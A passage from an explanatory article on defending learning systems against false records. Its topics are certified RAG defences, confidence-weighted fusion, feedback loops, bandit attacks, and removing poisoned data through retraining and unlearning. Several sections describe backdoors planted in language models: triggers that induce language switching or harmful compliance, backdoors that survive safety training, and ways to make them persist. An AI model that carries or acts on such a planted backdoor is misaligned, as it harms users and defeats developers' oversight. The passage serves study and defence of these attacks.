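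*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it takes a vote. For a short written answer, it counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then gives the model the common keywords, without the passages, and asks for a final answer. A false passage can add at most one to the count of any keyword, however often it repeats the word. A second version combines the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

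They then calculated certified accuracy, the share of questions guaranteed a correct answer whatever the attacker writes. With one malicious passage among ten, two models with 7 billion parameters each had a certified accuracy of 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 26–38% on short-answer questions. Without an attack, the models' accuracy was 78–81% on multiple-choice questions and 53–71% on short-answer questions. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

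Certified accuracy is a worst-case figure, and the defence did better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in at most 15% of cases, compared with up to 97% for short answers without the defence. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence. The researchers used only 100 questions from each question set, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

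Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, note that reducing an answer to keywords loses information. Their method also answers from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check each pair of answers for contradictions. The main model receives only the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If the check never errs and fewer than half the documents are false, this removes every false one. For a check that sometimes errs, their proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents, and the chance that a false document remains falls as the number of documents grows.

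The contradiction test is about 91% accurate on ordinary examples, but only 70% on examples designed to be hard. The proof also assumes that false documents contradict honest ones. If nobody else has written about a subject, as with the BBC journalist's hot-dog championship, there may be no honest answer to contradict. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for RobustRAG, which can work only if honest passages that help answer the question outnumber the malicious ones.

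Xiang and colleagues ignore a page's search rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues use it, arguing that search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. For small collections, their method uses rank only to choose between equally large sets of documents, so a high rank does little to help a false page. For large collections, their method samples documents by apparent reliability, so it depends more on rank.

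Work on provable defences continued in 2026. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines the model's internal representations of them. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is false. *RAGSentinel* (2026) is also designed to reach a certifiable consensus. Such a guarantee covers only a limited number of false documents, and a single attacker can exceed that number. For example, an operator who runs six of the ten websites that a search returns can outvote the other four.

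### Weights that follow apparent confidence

A simple vote counts every stream equally, but many systems give more weight to streams that seem more reliable. This improves accuracy when errors are accidental, but an attacker may be able to gain a high weight for a stream they control.

A car can estimate its position from satellite signals and from its own wheel and motion sensors. The usual formula weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. Suppose an attacker broadcasts strong counterfeit satellite signals that put the car 30 metres from its true position. Because the signals are clear, the receiver reports a typical error of only 1 metre. The car's own sensors give the true position, but their typical error is 5 metres. The satellite position therefore gets a weight of 25/26, and the combined estimate is almost 29 metres off, compared with 15 metres for a plain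 average.

The attacker can also time the attack for just after a tunnel. The position estimate from the motion sensors becomes less certain the longer it goes without a reliable position to correct it, so the satellite signal gets the most weight at that point.

Some systems instead weight each source by its recent agreement with the combined estimate, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose the car starts by giving the satellite position 60% of the weight, so its estimate is 18 metres off. That is 12 metres from the satellite position and 18 from the position given by the car's own sensors. If the car now resets the weights in inverse proportion to the squares of these distances, the satellite position gets 69% and the estimate moves to 20.8 metres from the truth. Two more rounds move it to 25.1 and then 28.9 metres. Each round squares the ratio of the two weights, so the source that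 starts with more weight ends up with nearly all of it, and in this case the car's accurate sensors appear faulty.

Dong and colleagues' program for detecting copied data had a similar weakness. An attacker gained influence by supplying true values for everything except the one that mattered. A stream's accuracy on other questions is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate on the question an attacker cares about.

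Switching from a weighted average to a weighted median doesn't necessarily help. The median's breakdown point is half of the total weight, so a source with 60% of the weight can determine the result alone. A safer design would calculate the weights from a trusted reference, or from a period before any attack, and keep every source well below half. Two sources can't both be below half, so the car would need a third, such as a camera that compares the street with a map.

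### When most of the records are false

If most records are false, voting cannot find the truth. But Charikar and colleagues showed that a learner can often still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning. A few verified records can then be enough to pick the right candidate.

Suppose 50 honest reports for the back road centre on 10 minutes and 100 false ones centre on 20, with the same spread. The median is nearly 19 minutes, but the reports form two clear groups, so the service can list 10 and 20 minutes as candidates. If the service assumes that at least a third of the reports are honest, it can ignore any group smaller than a third of the total, which leaves at most three candidates.

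The service then sends a test car. If the drive takes less than 15 minutes, the service chooses the 10-minute group, and otherwise the 20-minute group. With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, this picks the wrong group only about 0.6% of the time. A single drive would typically be off by 2 minutes, whereas the average of the 50 honest reports is typically off by about 0.28 minutes. The test car therefore makes a large untrusted dataset useful, even though most of it is false.

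The number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 16 takes roughly four times as many records as choosing between two. The verified records have to come from the same conditions as the honest data; for example, a test drive at night can't show which of two rush-hour figures is right.

A careful attacker can make the list less useful. If the false reports centre on 12 minutes instead of 20, they overlap with the honest ones and the service can't separate the two groups. According to Charikar and colleagues, false records similar to the honest ones can bias the result only slightly, while very different ones form a group that the learner can separate. The size of that slight bias depends on the honest share. When half or more of the records are false, their limit on the error is roughly the spread of the honest records divided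 by the square root of the honest share. On the back road, that is about 3.5 minutes, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the half-minute error that diverts traffic. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods all produced lists of low accuracy, so the candidate picked with trusted data had a large error.

For a single road, a few dozen test drives would be simpler and make the phone reports unnecessary. The list is more useful for a model with thousands of parameters, when nobody can verify enough records to train it from scratch. If the service can't verify any records, it can still show drivers both candidates, or avoid diverting traffic until it knows more.

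## Working out whether the error will fade by itself

Even a careful vote among streams lets some error through, and the defender then has to judge whether new honest records will correct it. That depends on whether the attacker has stopped, whether honest records about the same fact keep arriving, and whether the system still learns from them.

### If the injection stops

Suppose the travel-time service starts on day 1, and the attacker sends 100 reports of 20 minutes on that day only. Every day also brings 1,000 honest reports that average 10 minutes. If the service averages every report it has ever received, the error after t days is

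(100 × 10) / (1,000t + 100)

The false reports stay in the data, but they make up a shrinking share of it. The service could speed this up by averaging only the last seven days' reports, or by reducing each report's weight by 10% a day. The table gives the error in minutes.

| Method | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report counts equally | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
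| Last seven days only | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% less weight each day | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

With the 10% discount, a false report loses half its weight in about 6.6 days. The error halves at about the same rate in a service that has run for months, but it falls faster at first in a new service because honest reports are still accumulating.

When every report counts equally, how fast the error fades depends on how many honest reports arrive, not on how much time passes. After this attack, it takes 1,900 honest reports to bring the error down to half a minute, the level at which the service stops diverting drivers to the side street. The main road gets that many in two days, but the back road gets only 50 a day, so the error there takes 38 days to fade. More extreme false values make the error last longer. If the 100 false reports had contained a value of 500 minutes,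 the error would take 98 days to fade even on the main road, unless the service capped the values.

The error will not fade if the system has stopped learning. If a carmaker trains a travel-time model once on false records and installs it in its cars, drivers will get the same wrong time for as long as they own the car. A false note in an AI assistant's memory also stays until someone changes it. If a developer copies a Wikipedia page before volunteers revert a false edit, the copy will still contain the error.

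### If the injection continues

If the attacker sends 100 false reports every day, the false and honest reports grow in proportion. The error after t days is 1,000t / 1,100t, or 0.91 minutes, however long the service waits. Discounting old reports makes no difference, because the new ones contain the same share of false reports.

Statisticians have a more general version of this result. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of a set of possible answers and updates the probabilities as data arrive. If one of the answers is right and the data are honest, the probability normally concentrates on that answer. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined the case where none of the learner's possible answers describes how the data arise. He showed that, under certain conditions, the probability still concentrates on a limited set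 of answers.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) describes how, in a wide class of models, a Bayesian learner settles on the answer closest to the distribution that produces its data. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much worse an answer predicts the data than the real distribution would.

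During an attack, the data come from a distribution that includes the attacker's reports. Suppose the service models all reports as normally distributed around the true travel time, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If 9.1% of the reports are false and give a time of about 20 minutes, the closest normal curve is centred at 10.91 minutes. More data would only make the service more certain of that value.

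Berk also found that the learner may be left with more than one answer and never settle on one. Suppose the service considers only two travel times, 10 and 12 minutes. True reports average 10, but one report in ten is a false 20, so all the reports together average 11, halfway between the two. Chance runs of high or low reports then keep moving the service from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. Someone watching its estimates might think that conditions on the road were changing.

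The service can avoid these errors by dropping the assumption that every report is honest. A model that allows for a second group of reports could separate the two groups, as in the earlier example of the back road. More data would make its estimate of each group more accurate, but it would still handle false reports of 12 minutes poorly.

### How fast a system should forget

A service that forgets quickly gets rid of old false reports sooner, but has fewer honest reports to offset new false ones. The table compares four methods for a service that has run for a year without an attack. The attacker again sends reports of 20 minutes.

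| Reports in the average | False reports needed to cause a half-minute error in one day | Days needed at 100 false reports a day | Days that a one-minute error from a one-day attack stays above half a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's only | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| Last seven days | 369 | 4 | 7 |
| All, with 10% less weight each day | 527 | 8 | 8 |
| All, with equal weight | about 19,200 | about 400 | about 400 |

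The service that never forgets is very hard to mislead in a day, but if someone manages it, the error can last more than a year. If roadworks raised the true travel time to 15 minutes, the service's estimate would rise by only about 0.4 minutes in the first month.

The length of the service's memory doesn't change how many false reports an attacker needs to sustain an error. To hold the estimate half a minute too high, the attacker must supply about 5% of the reports, or 53 a day on this road, whichever method the service uses. Sending them in bursts doesn't reduce the total, since against the seven-day average it takes 369 false reports on one day of each week to match the effect of 53 a day. The service should therefore choose its memory length to suit how quickly traffic conditions change, and rely on other defences against a persistent attacker.

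It could also keep both a short-term average and a long-term one. A gap between them would show that the reports had changed recently. The gap alone would not show whether an attack or real traffic caused the change, but the roadside sensors could.

### If a false belief reduces honest observation

These calculations assume that the number of honest reports does not depend on the service's estimates. But a navigation service influences where people drive, so a wrong estimate of conditions on a road can reduce the number of honest reports from that road.

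Suppose the service uses only today's reports. The attacker's 100 false reports raise the estimate enough to send most drivers to the side street, so only 50 honest reports a day remain. The false reports are now two thirds of the total, and the estimate rises to 16.7 minutes. The attacker needed 53 false reports a day to start the diversion but could now keep it going with three.

The diversion also slows recovery. The service that averages every report needs 1,900 honest ones to recover from a one-day attack. The first day brings 1,000. Without a diversion, the second day would supply the other 900, but the diversion cuts honest reports to 50 a day, so they take 18 days. If every driver left the main road, no honest reports would arrive and the error would never fade, even though the attacker had stopped.

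On a real road, traffic would partly correct the error. The main road would get faster as it emptied and the side street would get slower, so the remaining reports might lead drivers back sooner than this calculation suggests. Other systems lack this correction, and some make the error harder to correct.

### Predictive policing

Police forces use predictive policing systems, which learn from records of past crime, to decide where to send patrols. Officers mostly discover crimes in the places they visit, so the system's predictions influence its future data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed that this feedback can produce lasting errors even when every record is true.

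"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models two areas and one officer as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides which area the officer visits. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

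If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols should end up evenly split. In the urn model, they settle at a random split, and an area's long-run share of the patrols equals, on average, its share of the starting balls. If the police begin with ten recorded crimes in each area, each area can expect half of the patrols. Adding ten false records to one area at the start would raise its expected share to two thirds, and the honest records that followed would not bring it back down.

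If the crime rates differ at all, one area eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model its share approaches 100%, because more patrols there lead to more recorded crimes, which lead to more patrols.

Ensign and colleagues then ran simulations with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols divided between it and the second busiest, but it ended up with all of them. The researchers made the model forget old records by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. This didn't solve the problem, because the new records came from the same lopsided patrols as the old ones.

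Residents' crime reports are a partial remedy, since residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. When these reports counted as much as the officers' discoveries, the error shrank but didn't disappear. For the two Oakland areas, the model's formula implies that the busier one would get about 60% of the patrols. So a second source of records that doesn't depend on the system's decisions helps, but the system also has to correct for how it collected the first.

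The correction that worked was to discard some of the officers' records, with a larger share discarded from the area they visit more. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. When the crime rates are equal, this leaves the same number of records from each area, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The simulated patrols then appeared to settle at the right split. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, although the results remained noisy.

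The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how often it happens, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that real crime reports are skewed. It also corrects only errors that come from where officers look, so a false record that someone deliberately adds would still count.

### Attacks on systems that learn by trial and error

A bandit algorithm learns by trying options and recording the results. A news site, for example, may use one to try several articles and then mostly show the one that gets the most clicks. The algorithm gets a result only for the option it chose, so an attacker who makes a good option look bad also makes the algorithm less likely to collect the results that would correct the error.

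*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little an attacker has to alter as a result. The attacker in the paper wants the learner to choose one inferior option nearly every time, and can see each choice and its result and change the result before it reaches the learner. This attack alters records rather than injecting them, but the feedback works in a similar way.

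One of the learners they attacked normally chooses the option with the best average so far, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring. In their experiment, the chance of a random choice in round t was 1/t. Whenever the learner tried the better option, the attacker lowered the result just enough to make that option's average worse than the target option's. The learner then went back to the target, and the attacker didn't need to act again until the next random choice.

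In 10,000 rounds, this learner makes only about ten random choices, and about half of those fall on the target anyway. Another 90,000 rounds add only about two more. The total amount of falsification the attacker needs therefore grows with the logarithm of time. In the experiment, the learner chose the inferior option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. Jun and colleagues got a similar result with another common algorithm, which chose the inferior option in all but two of 10 million rounds.

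The attacker has to alter far fewer results to make the alternatives look bad than to make the inferior option look better, because the learner stops trying options that look bad. If the attacker improved the inferior option's results instead, the learner would choose that option almost every time once the attack succeeded, and the attacker would have to alter the result each time.

These were small simulations with two options, and the attacker could change a result by any amount. A real system may accept only clicks or star ratings, which limits each change. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that the weakness extends to algorithms designed for situations where an opponent may choose the results, provided that their average performance approaches that of the best single option over time. An attacker can make any such algorithm choose the target option in a share of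 rounds that approaches 100%, while the total amount of change to the results grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

A route planner that learns from its own trips would have the same weakness. An attacker could keep nearly all of its traffic on the side street by making the main road look slow the few times the planner tried it. This would be easy even for an attacker who could only add false reports, because those trips would produce so few honest reports.

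The planner could make the attack harder to sustain by exploring at a fixed rate. If it always sent 1% of drivers along a randomly chosen route, the attacker would have to keep interfering with those trips, and the total interference needed would grow in proportion to time. Some of the randomly routed drivers would have slower journeys, so the service would have to decide how much delay to accept for this protection.

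### If beliefs return as records

A system may also learn from its own earlier answers. Suppose another website copies the service's travel times, and the service collects them as if they were new readings. Suppose also that the attacker has stopped and the service uses only today's records. Without the copies, the error would be gone the next day. If copies of yesterday's estimate make up half of the records, the error halves each day. If they make up 90%, it takes about 6.6 days to halve, and if no other records arrive, it never fades.

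Developers of language models face a similar problem, because the web text they collect now includes a lot of text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned that training on model output can damage models. Other researchers replied that keeping the original data limits this damage. The travel-time example shows why this remedy helps in that case but doesn't work against false records.

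Suppose the first model learns from 1,000 honest reports. Each later model learns from 1,000 artificial reports that its predecessor generates, with the usual standard deviation of 2 minutes. Every generation adds a random error of typically 0.063 minutes to those it inherits. After 100 generations the total error is typically

0.063 × √100 = 0.63 minutes

If each model also re-estimates how much travel times vary, its best-fitting estimate of that variation is, on average, slightly too low. Over many generations, unusual values such as long delays disappear.

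Now suppose each model learns from the original reports and all the artificial ones so far. The second model's new reports are half of its data, so their random error counts half as much. The third model's count a third as much, and so on. The variance of the total error can never exceed

0.004 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.004 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0066

where 0.004 is the variance that one set of 1,000 reports contributes. The typical error therefore stays below about 0.08 minutes, however many generations follow.

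If the original data contain the attacker's 100 reports, however, the first model learns 10.91 minutes and generates reports that average about 10.91. The error persists whether the next model learns from those generated reports alone or from the original data as well, because the original data contain the same false reports. Only new honest observations of the road can reduce the error.

### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

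People can also turn a false belief into new records. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax Wikipedia articles about people, things or events that never existed. Most were caught quickly and had little effect, but a small number lasted a long time and were widely cited by other websites. Anyone who then checked such an article against the web would find sources that seemed to confirm it.

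More readers don't necessarily solve this, because people are not particularly good at recognising hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues' automated classifier was much better than people at telling hoax Wikipedia articles from genuine ones. Hoaxes differed from genuine articles in their structure and content, in how well other parts of Wikipedia connected to them, and in the editors who created them. Some of these clues are outside the article's text, so a person who judges only whether the text sounds plausible will miss them.

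The hoaxes also show why a high early rate of correction can be misleading. Suppose that each day editors have a 50% chance of catching each of 900 hoaxes, but only a 1% chance of catching each of another 100. After ten days, only about 91 of the 1,000 hoaxes remain, but ten days later about 82 are still there. Almost all the hoaxes that survive the first ten days are the kind editors rarely catch, so a defender shouldn't assume that the last errors will disappear as fast as the first.

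### How long planted behaviour lasts in language models

A language model has no moving window that drops old records. A false document changes the model's parameters during training, and later training may or may not undo the effect. A developer would want to know whether the 250-document backdoors described earlier disappear as training continues on clean text.

Souly and colleagues tested this with a different backdoor. They resumed training the open model Pythia on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text only, for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. With one mixture, the backdoor weakened faster at first than with another, but it was stronger after 3,000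 steps. They tested only three mixtures and did not claim to know what makes a backdoor last.

In another run, they gave the model five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch training. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. With that kind of decline, if the first 100 clean steps lowered the success rate by some amount, it would take about 900 more to lower it by half that amount again, and another 9,000 to lower it by the same half. A discounted average, by comparison, loses the same fraction of its error every day.

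Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find while it is still active. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Further clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. A developer who had noticed the odd behaviour might have thought the problem had gone away.

The results for fine-tuning were more encouraging. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Training the model on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Mixing the same number of clean examples in with the poisoned ones had made little difference, so the order of the data mattered as well as the amount.

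The order also had a less expected effect. Twenty poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning were enough to plant a backdoor, which lasted until the clean examples had fully removed it. The same number at the end was not enough. Souly and colleagues suggest that the clean training made the behaviour harder to learn, though they have no good explanation for this.

Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour works faster. Fine-tuning versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the language-switching backdoor on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. The researchers could choose these examples because they knew that the backdoor involved German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't do this, and has to rely on ordinary training happening to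 oppose it.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted behaviour survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were false. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and trained them further on people's preferences between answers. The results depended on what the false documents taught:

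| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived, more clearly in larger models |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false comparison as fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

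Zhang and colleagues found that the models in the last row had not learned to comply reliably even before safety training. The models produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared, probably because they had too little training to answer coherently. A developer who found no backdoor after safety training might wrongly credit that training with removing a backdoor that had never worked.

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were false. The preference for a product is more worrying in one respect, because it can affect anyone who asks about that product, without a trigger. In Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, by contrast, clean fine-tuning removed much of a similar preference. The two teams used different models, documents and later training, so these results don't give a general rate of fading.

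The two backdoor studies also contradict each other less than they seem to, because Souly and colleagues used later training that opposed the planted behaviour, whereas Zhang and colleagues used general chatbot training. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their false documents as conversations, to make the effect more likely to carry over to a chatbot. Their models had seen only about 5% of the text in a full training run, so neither study settles what would happen in a commercial model.

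Model size may also affect whether the error fades. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

Most of these backdoors were not designed to last through many later updates. More recent experiments suggest that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer by choosing poisoned examples whose effect on the model is similar to that of ordinary tasks. Later training on ordinary tasks then disturbs the backdoor less. Backdoors made this way survived several rounds of fine-tuning almost intact. A developer therefore can't assume that a backdoor will fade just because simpler ones did.

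### When waiting is enough

A defender can work down this table and stop at the first row that fits. If that row allows waiting, the defender still has to decide whether the harm in the meantime is acceptable.

| Situation | What happens to the error | Is waiting enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The system no longer learns about the fact, as with a finished model or a stored note | It stays until someone changes it | No |
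| The attacker keeps supplying the same share of the records | It settles at a fixed level, however much data arrives | No |
| No new honest records arrive, or every new record repeats the system's own output | It doesn't fade | No |
| A language model has learned a planted behaviour, and training continues on clean text | It may almost disappear or survive, and tests can miss it if nobody knows the trigger | No |
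| The false belief reduces the number of honest records, or some new records repeat the system's output | It fades slowly, and a few new false records may keep it going | Only if the defender can restore enough honest observation |
| Honest records keep arriving, and the system gives all records equal weight | It fades as they accumulate, within days on a busy road but over weeks on a quiet one | Yes, if enough honest records will arrive in time |
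| Honest records keep arriving, and the system forgets old ones | It disappears when the false records leave the window, or halves at a steady rate | Usually |

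## Removing false records and their effects

When waiting isn't enough, someone has to remove the false records and whatever the system learned from them. Removing what it learned is often much harder.

### The order of work

Once the defender has found an injection, the work goes in this order:

1. Stop the system from learning from the suspect stream, and keep a copy of what the stream has sent.
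2. Date the first false record.
3. Find everything else that the same contributor wrote.
4. List what the system derived from those records, such as stored summaries, later models and decisions.
5. Choose a repair, carry it out and test it.

The service can keep running after the stream is frozen, using the roadside sensors for the affected roads while someone investigates the phones. The defender needs the copy of the false records to trace their author, and some repairs use it too.

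The first false record usually arrives before the alarm. An attacker who starts with two false reports a day and adds two more each day takes 27 days to reach the 53 a day that divert traffic. If the defender assumes the attack began when traffic moved, nearly four weeks of false reports will stay in the data. A safer method is to start from one confirmed false report and trace its account, device and internet address back to their first appearance.

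This search will also catch some honest people, since many phones can share an address. Deleting their reports does little harm to an average. Deleting 100 of the 1,000 honest reports raises the random error from 0.063 to 0.067 minutes, whereas missing 20 of the 100 false ones leaves a bias of 0.2 minutes. But the defender should select reports by who sent them, because deleting every high value would also delete the real delays.

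The defender can easily miss some of the items derived from a false record. For example, an assistant may have included a false note in a summary, then used the summary to write other notes. Some effects lie outside the system, such as a copy of the false travel time on another website or a decision about a patient based on the wrong person's records. The defender can't reverse these by editing the system's data and has to tell the people affected.

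### What the logs must contain

Each repair depends on provenance that someone recorded before the attack.

| Repair | Suitable for | What the defender must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records and recompute | Averages, search indexes, stored notes | The author and date of each record, its contribution to any total, and a list of the items derived from it |
| Return to an earlier version | Any system with saved versions | Dated copies, and the honest records that arrived since |
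| Retrain from scratch | Trained models | The full training data with sources, and the training code and settings |
| Retrain one partition | Models trained on separate parts of the data | The part that each record went into, and a saved model for each part |
| Repair the trained model | Models too expensive to retrain | Some verified records, and often the false records or the trigger |

Suppose the service saves a copy every seven days, the attack began on day 12, and the defender discovers it on day 30. The newest safe copy is from day 7. The service can restore it and then add the honest reports from days 8 to 30, if it kept them. If the defender wrongly dates the attack to day 15 and restores the copy from day 14, they also restore three days of false reports.

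### Why deletion works for an average

An average keeps each record's contribution separate. The 1,100 reports on the road add up to 12,000 minutes, of which the false ones contribute 2,000. Subtracting them gives

(12,000 − 2,000) / (1,100 − 100) = 10 minutes

which is exactly what the service would have calculated without the attack. A search index is similar. Once the operator deletes a false page from it, the next search can't return that page, although any saved answers that relied on the page need deleting separately.

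A neural network doesn't store contributions in this way. Training changes the parameters θ in small steps. In a simple version, the step for record z<sub>t</sub> is

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − η∇ℓ(z<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>)

where ℓ is the error on that record, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Deleting z<sub>t</sub> from the dataset afterwards leaves θ as it was. Even subtracting the step that z<sub>t</sub> caused would not be enough, because every later step started from parameters that z<sub>t</sub> had already shifted.

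### Retraining, in full or in part

The simplest reliable repair is to retrain the model without the false records. This removes their influence completely, but Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that retraining is often impractical for large models. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation needed for exact removal by dividing the data, as in the partition voting described earlier, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one model.

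Suppose a developer divides 100,000 records at random among 50 parts of 2,000. Removing one false record means retraining one model, which costs 2% of the original training. With k false records, the expected number of models to retrain is about

50 × [1 − (49/50)<sup>k</sup>]

| False records | Models to retrain | Share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 18% |
| 100 | 43.4 | 87% |

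So random partitioning saves very little against an attacker with 100 records. The developer can do better by putting all of a contributor's records in the same part, but an attacker with 100 Sybil identities would still reach most of the parts.

Saving copies of each model during training reduces the retraining further. If each model trains on its records in date order, in ten equal stages, and the developer keeps a copy after each stage, removing a false record from the eighth stage means repeating only the last three. That is 0.6% of the original training, but the developer has to store 500 copies. As with partition voting, dividing the data may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

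Retraining removes only the false records the defender identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any that remain can put the backdoor into the new model. When the system learns an average, finding 80 of the 100 false reports cuts the error from 0.91 to 0.20 minutes, but a backdoor may not weaken in proportion. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents in a language model's training data and the defender found 80% of them, 400 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

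### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, to honour people's requests to delete their data. Fully retraining the model without those records achieves this exactly, but most recent methods are approximations that aim to use much less computation.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate methods on poisoned models. The main image experiments used a classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs, and the text experiments used GPT-2, an early language model, trained to judge film reviews. The attacks altered existing training records, typically 1.5% to 2.5% of them. The test conditions were generous, since each method received a complete list of the altered records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

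No method removed the effects of every attack. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an attack that used 1,250 altered photographs and was meant to worsen the classifier's overall performance.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the altered photographs | 89.2% |
| Further training on the other photographs | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to match the old model except on the altered photographs | 84.2% |
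| Further training of the last few layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last few layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the altered photographs | 10%, the same as guessing |

Further training appears to work well here, but it typically failed against attacks that changed the answer for one chosen image. The attack in the table is also unusually strong because the researchers put no limit on how much it could change a photograph, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

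Gradient ascent reverses the training step to raise the model's error on the false records, but it can overshoot. In the travel-time model, it would lower the estimate from 10.91 to 10 minutes and then below that, because the error on the false 20-minute reports keeps rising as the estimate falls. The defender needs other evidence to know when to stop.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. False records move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a method with limited computation can't move it all the way back. They may also move it in a direction that training on honest records hardly affects. The researchers found support for both ideas, but only in much simpler models.

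Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, and that one method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster studied the more realistic case where the defender has found only some of the false records. Their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method called SSD. But SSD had already failed when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it with every false record identified, and they attribute its earlier successes to weaker attacks.

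*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a safer way to use gradient ascent on a model that summarises text. The method takes at most 50 small steps, tests the model on 500 clean examples after every ten, and restores the previous copy if the score falls below 95% of its original value. With about 1,000 detected false records, this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely changes the quality of the summaries. The 95% rule protects only the model's ordinary ability, so a separate test is needed to check whether the false records still affect the model.

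The general problem of removing false records and their effects remains open. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get much worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated records. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, but it also describes matching a retrained model as a difficult standard to meet after poisoning.

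An attacker can also design records to exploit or hinder unlearning. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker puts a trigger both in records of the class it wants the model to choose wrongly and in records that the operator will later remove. The two sets initially counteract each other. Unlearning the second set reduces this effect, and in some cases the attack's success rate more than doubled. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes another attack, by Marchant and colleagues, whose records make approximate unlearning so inaccurate that the operator has to retrain in full more often.

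### Diluting a backdoor in a language model

A different approach doesn't require the defender to find any false records. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, consider a customer who sends a language model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets it back with a backdoor. Their method, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, has two parts:

- The customer fine-tunes the original model on about 10% of the training data, which the customer knows to be clean, and then blends its parameters with those of the suspect model.
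- When someone uses the blended model, a program adds dictionary definitions of the main words in the request, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger.

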